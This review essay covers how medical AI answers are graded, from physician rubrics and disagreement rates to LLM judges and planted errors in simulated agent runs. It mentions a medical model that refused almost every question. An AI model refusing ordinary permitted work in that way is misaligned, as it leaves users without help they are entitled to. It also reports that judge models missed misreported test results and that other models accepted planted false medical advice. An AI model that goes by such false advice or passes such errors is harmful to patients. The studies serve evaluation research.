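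Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its points divided by the most it could have earned. The table shows invented criteria for the patient who asks whether leftover antibiotics will help a sore throat.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that viruses cause most sore throats and antibiotics don't kill viruses | +8 | Yes | Yes |
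| Names signs that need a doctor soon, such as trouble breathing | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how long the throat has been sore | +5 | No | No |
| Tells the patient to take the leftover tablets | −9 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |

A grader using these criteria doesn't need to know whether antibiotics kill viruses, because the first criterion includes that fact. Grading then requires only reading, so a lay rater could in principle do it too. But the criteria cover only the mistakes that a physician foresaw. If answer A also recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and no criterion mentioned doses, it would still score 75%.

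### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians who graded the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases, while pairs of physicians disagreed in about 22%. The usual measure is kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa here is roughly 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.354 = 0.38, which is modest for experts.

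Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was unsettled, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain.

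Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but none graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at borderline breast biopsies a second time and repeated their first diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

GPT-4.1, the model judge in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the subject. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. HealthBench has no answer key apart from the physicians' judgments, so it can't be used to measure how many plausible errors physicians accept, though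 they presumably accept far fewer than lay raters do.

### What physicians' grading costs

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few estimates of how long medically trained readers take to rate AI answers. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns spent about 1,000 hours preparing 40 rare-disease cases and giving 5,600 scores to AI answers. Each reader gave an answer seven scores, so one reading took about 75 minutes, including a share of the preparation. At that rate, 1,000 answers would take 1,250 hours, compared with 11 hours for lay readers at the pace of Huang and Hong's participants. Ordinary questions would take less time than rare diseases, but the gap would still be large.

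Written criteria spread this cost because a model judge can apply them to any number of new answers, but the criteria still need regular replacement as models improve. *HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 successor, uses conversations written by physicians, and three or more physicians write and revise the criteria for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside that product and 48.1 on its own, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

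The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and then ran its own models on it. OpenAI did choose examples that were difficult for its models, which should have lowered their scores. The scoring criteria are a bigger problem for interpreting these numbers, because they reward coverage. A physician who writes three correct sentences earns nothing for the points left out, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the advice was wrong.

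OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians also compared whole answers, and that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those of other physicians. It also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. With billions of health messages a week, the flagging must be largely automatic, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well the software detects errors.

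### False advice planted in medical text

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested that ability in a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, although a press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three kinds of text that the researchers showed the models:

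- real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians had added one false recommendation
- 140 false health claims that physicians had picked from posts on public forums
- simulated cases containing misinformation, which two physicians had checked

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, when asked a neutrally worded question, the models accepted 46.1% of the false advice in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit. One of the discharge notes advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that wording affects these models' judgments more than correctness does.

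That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the two collections contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated well-known myths, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included refutations of them. The physicians' additions were new and sounded sensible, such as advice to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. A model also had to find the one false line in a whole discharge note. To isolate the effect of style, someone would have to write the same false advice in both styles.

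Omar and colleagues did hold the claims constant when they varied the question. Averaged over all three kinds of text, the models accepted 32% of false claims after a neutral question. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose slightly, to 35% when the question included a senior clinician's endorsement and to 34% when it included a warning of dire consequences for ignoring the advice. Acceptance fell sharply, to about one in eight, when the question included a statement that many people supported the claim.

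HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* notes that every prompt contained misinformation. The experiment therefore measured how often the models accepted false claims, not how well they could tell false claims from true ones. Mentioning a claim's popularity may have made the models more likely to reject any claim, including true ones. They readily flagged bad reasoning, reporting logical fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts.

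Larger models generally did better, although gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized model, also did very well. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted over 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly accepted under 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the worst model 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

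### Judges that had the right diagnosis

The models in that experiment had to rely on what they already knew, but Ajmal M. and colleagues gave their model judges the correct diagnosis. They collected 142 cases in which the human panel had scored an AI answer at 0.25 or less out of 1, then asked four models to grade the same answers using the panel's criteria. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval. Two of the models gave no valid score for a few answers.

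| Model judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 48% |

In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the stomach's outlet. The AI diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond the outlet, and gave a confident, well-organized explanation. The automated judges gave the answer full marks, although they only had to compare two diagnoses to see the mistake.

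The panel scored seven qualities, including reasoning and communication, so an answer could fail without giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but it approved 97.0% of the answers that reasoned poorly about alternative diagnoses, where it had no simple answer to compare them with. Llama approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses even though it was given the right one.

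The set contained no good answers, so we can't calculate discernment, but a judge that approves every bad answer can have little of it. All four models were small or already old in 2026, so we shouldn't assume that current ones do as badly.

### Newer models against physicians

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three much stronger judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) with physicians who had scored the same written answers.

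| Material | Agreement between physicians | Agreement of the best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Difficult cases from a medical journal | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best model did as well as a physician on three of the five tasks, but it was not the same model each time. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No model was consistently strict or lenient either. Claude's average score was 17 points below the physicians' on the journal cases and 4 points above theirs on the emergency patients. A developer would therefore have to test a judge separately on each kind of question.

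Buckley and colleagues got steadier results by training a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On three tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other. Like a reward model, it learned the physicians' habits along with their knowledge. When it gave full marks to one borderline diagnosis, the researchers suspected that it had copied the physicians' leniency.

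Other tests of recent judges give mixed results:

- For *ROUNDS* (2026), two resident physicians checked diagnoses that GPT-5-mini had accepted as matching the right option. They confirmed only 68.7% of them.
- In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with a physician about which answers contained a confident error (a kappa of 0.76), but less well about misapplied medical terms (0.42).
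- Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed half of each user's last message and asked whether the AI's answer dealt properly with the gap. Four current model judges approved between 66% and 84% of 50 answers. One independent clinician approved 52%.

Afrasyab calls the judges too permissive, but that depends on which clinician sets the standard. A second independent clinician approved 70%, which is within the judges' range. The judges also seemed to favour answers from their own company's models, though Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind in their three judges.

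### Planted errors beside correct versions

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measures discernment directly, which none of these comparisons does. It uses runs by AI agents that look up test results and order treatment in simulated hospital records. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a potassium dose ten times too high. Six openly available models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The table gives their average results.

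| What the judge saw | Discernment, error left the final answer unchanged | Discernment, error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Plus the records' replies | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

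When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not tell runs with errors from correct ones, even when the error was visible in that answer. They were in the same position as a lay reader judging the antibiotic sentences, and they also flagged more than half of the correct runs.

The records made the judges useful. The agent's own explanation did not help and sometimes hurt, lowering detection of misreported test results by 18 points. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that wrongly passed such errors. In nine, the judge noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. These judges had the information they needed to catch the error, which most lay readers lack.

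A judge's warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

### Which features mislead whom

The table sets these results beside the earlier findings on people. A dash means that none of these studies tested the combination.

| Feature | Lay readers | Physicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority or references | More trust with a doctor's name on accurate answers | Much less resistance to wrong advice when a source seemed to support it | Slightly more false claims accepted |
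| Popularity | Reassuring to some, suspicious to others | – | Far fewer false claims accepted |
| A fluent explanation | More agreement with wrong verdicts | – | Fewer misreported results caught |
| Clinical or scientific style | More trust in some experiments | – | More false advice accepted, though the claims differed |
| A label saying that AI wrote the text | Less trust in accurate answers | Lower accuracy scores | – |

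Signs of authority are the only feature here that seems to mislead lay readers, physicians and language models alike, and physicians seem to be strongly affected. Lay readers and models are both swayed by fluent explanations. Both probably overlook omissions too, since Ghafouri cites research in which judges of AI-written clinical notes noticed added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting what was missing. The groups differ most clearly in how popularity affects them. A preference for answers from one's own company, if it exists, is found only in models.

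The physicians' column has few entries because most of these studies use physicians as the standard of correctness, so they can't count a physician as wrong.

### Why different weaknesses are worth more together

Suppose that two judges each miss 30 of 100 wrong answers. If both miss the same 30, the second judge catches none of the errors the first missed, as with lay raters who share blind spots. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given wrong answer is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so about 9 of the 100 would get past both.

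| | Same weaknesses | Unrelated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that both judges miss | 30 | 9 |
| Wrong answers they disagree about | 0 | 42 |
| Right answers they disagree about | 0 | 86 |

A developer who rejects every answer that either judge flags lets through 9 wrong answers, compared with 30 when using one judge, but also rejects 88 right answers, compared with 45. Sending the 128 disputed answers to a physician would save most of those right answers, at about an eighth of the cost of having a physician read everything. This wouldn't help if both judges made the same mistakes, because they would never disagree and no answers would go to the physician.

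Ghafouri's six models came closer to sharing the same weaknesses. Six independent judges with the same individual detection rates, voting by majority, would have caught about 95% of the planted errors, but the models caught 87%. Their combined discernment was about 85 points, compared with 81 for the best model alone. A simple rule-based program that compared each step with the records was a worse judge overall, but adding it to a model helped more than adding another model.

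| Planted error | Caught by the program | Caught by a majority of models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported test result | 70% | 35% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |
| All errors, caught by either | 97% | 97% |

If the two had missed errors independently, together they would have caught 1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 96%, almost exactly the observed figure. The models caught 49% of misreported results on average individually but 35% by majority vote, as happens when most voters are wrong.

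The 97% somewhat overstates the program's performance, because Ghafouri kept only correct runs that the program had already passed. This ruled out false alarms, and the program would raise some in ordinary use.

Using model judges from several companies may not provide enough variety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. It also cites evidence that panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which pooling the models' verdicts improved agreement only a little.

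How a developer combines the judges also matters. When Buckley and colleagues pooled their three frontier models, the group agreed with physicians 44% of the time on the landmark cases, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because two poor judges outweighed a good one. Using different judges helps most when an objection from any one of them triggers a closer look.

Ghafouri's program could do its part of the work because test results and drug orders have fixed fields that software can compare. A chatbot's paragraph about a sore throat has fewer such fields. Software could still compare a stated dose with a drug reference or look up whether a cited article exists, and the quality of the prose would not affect either check.
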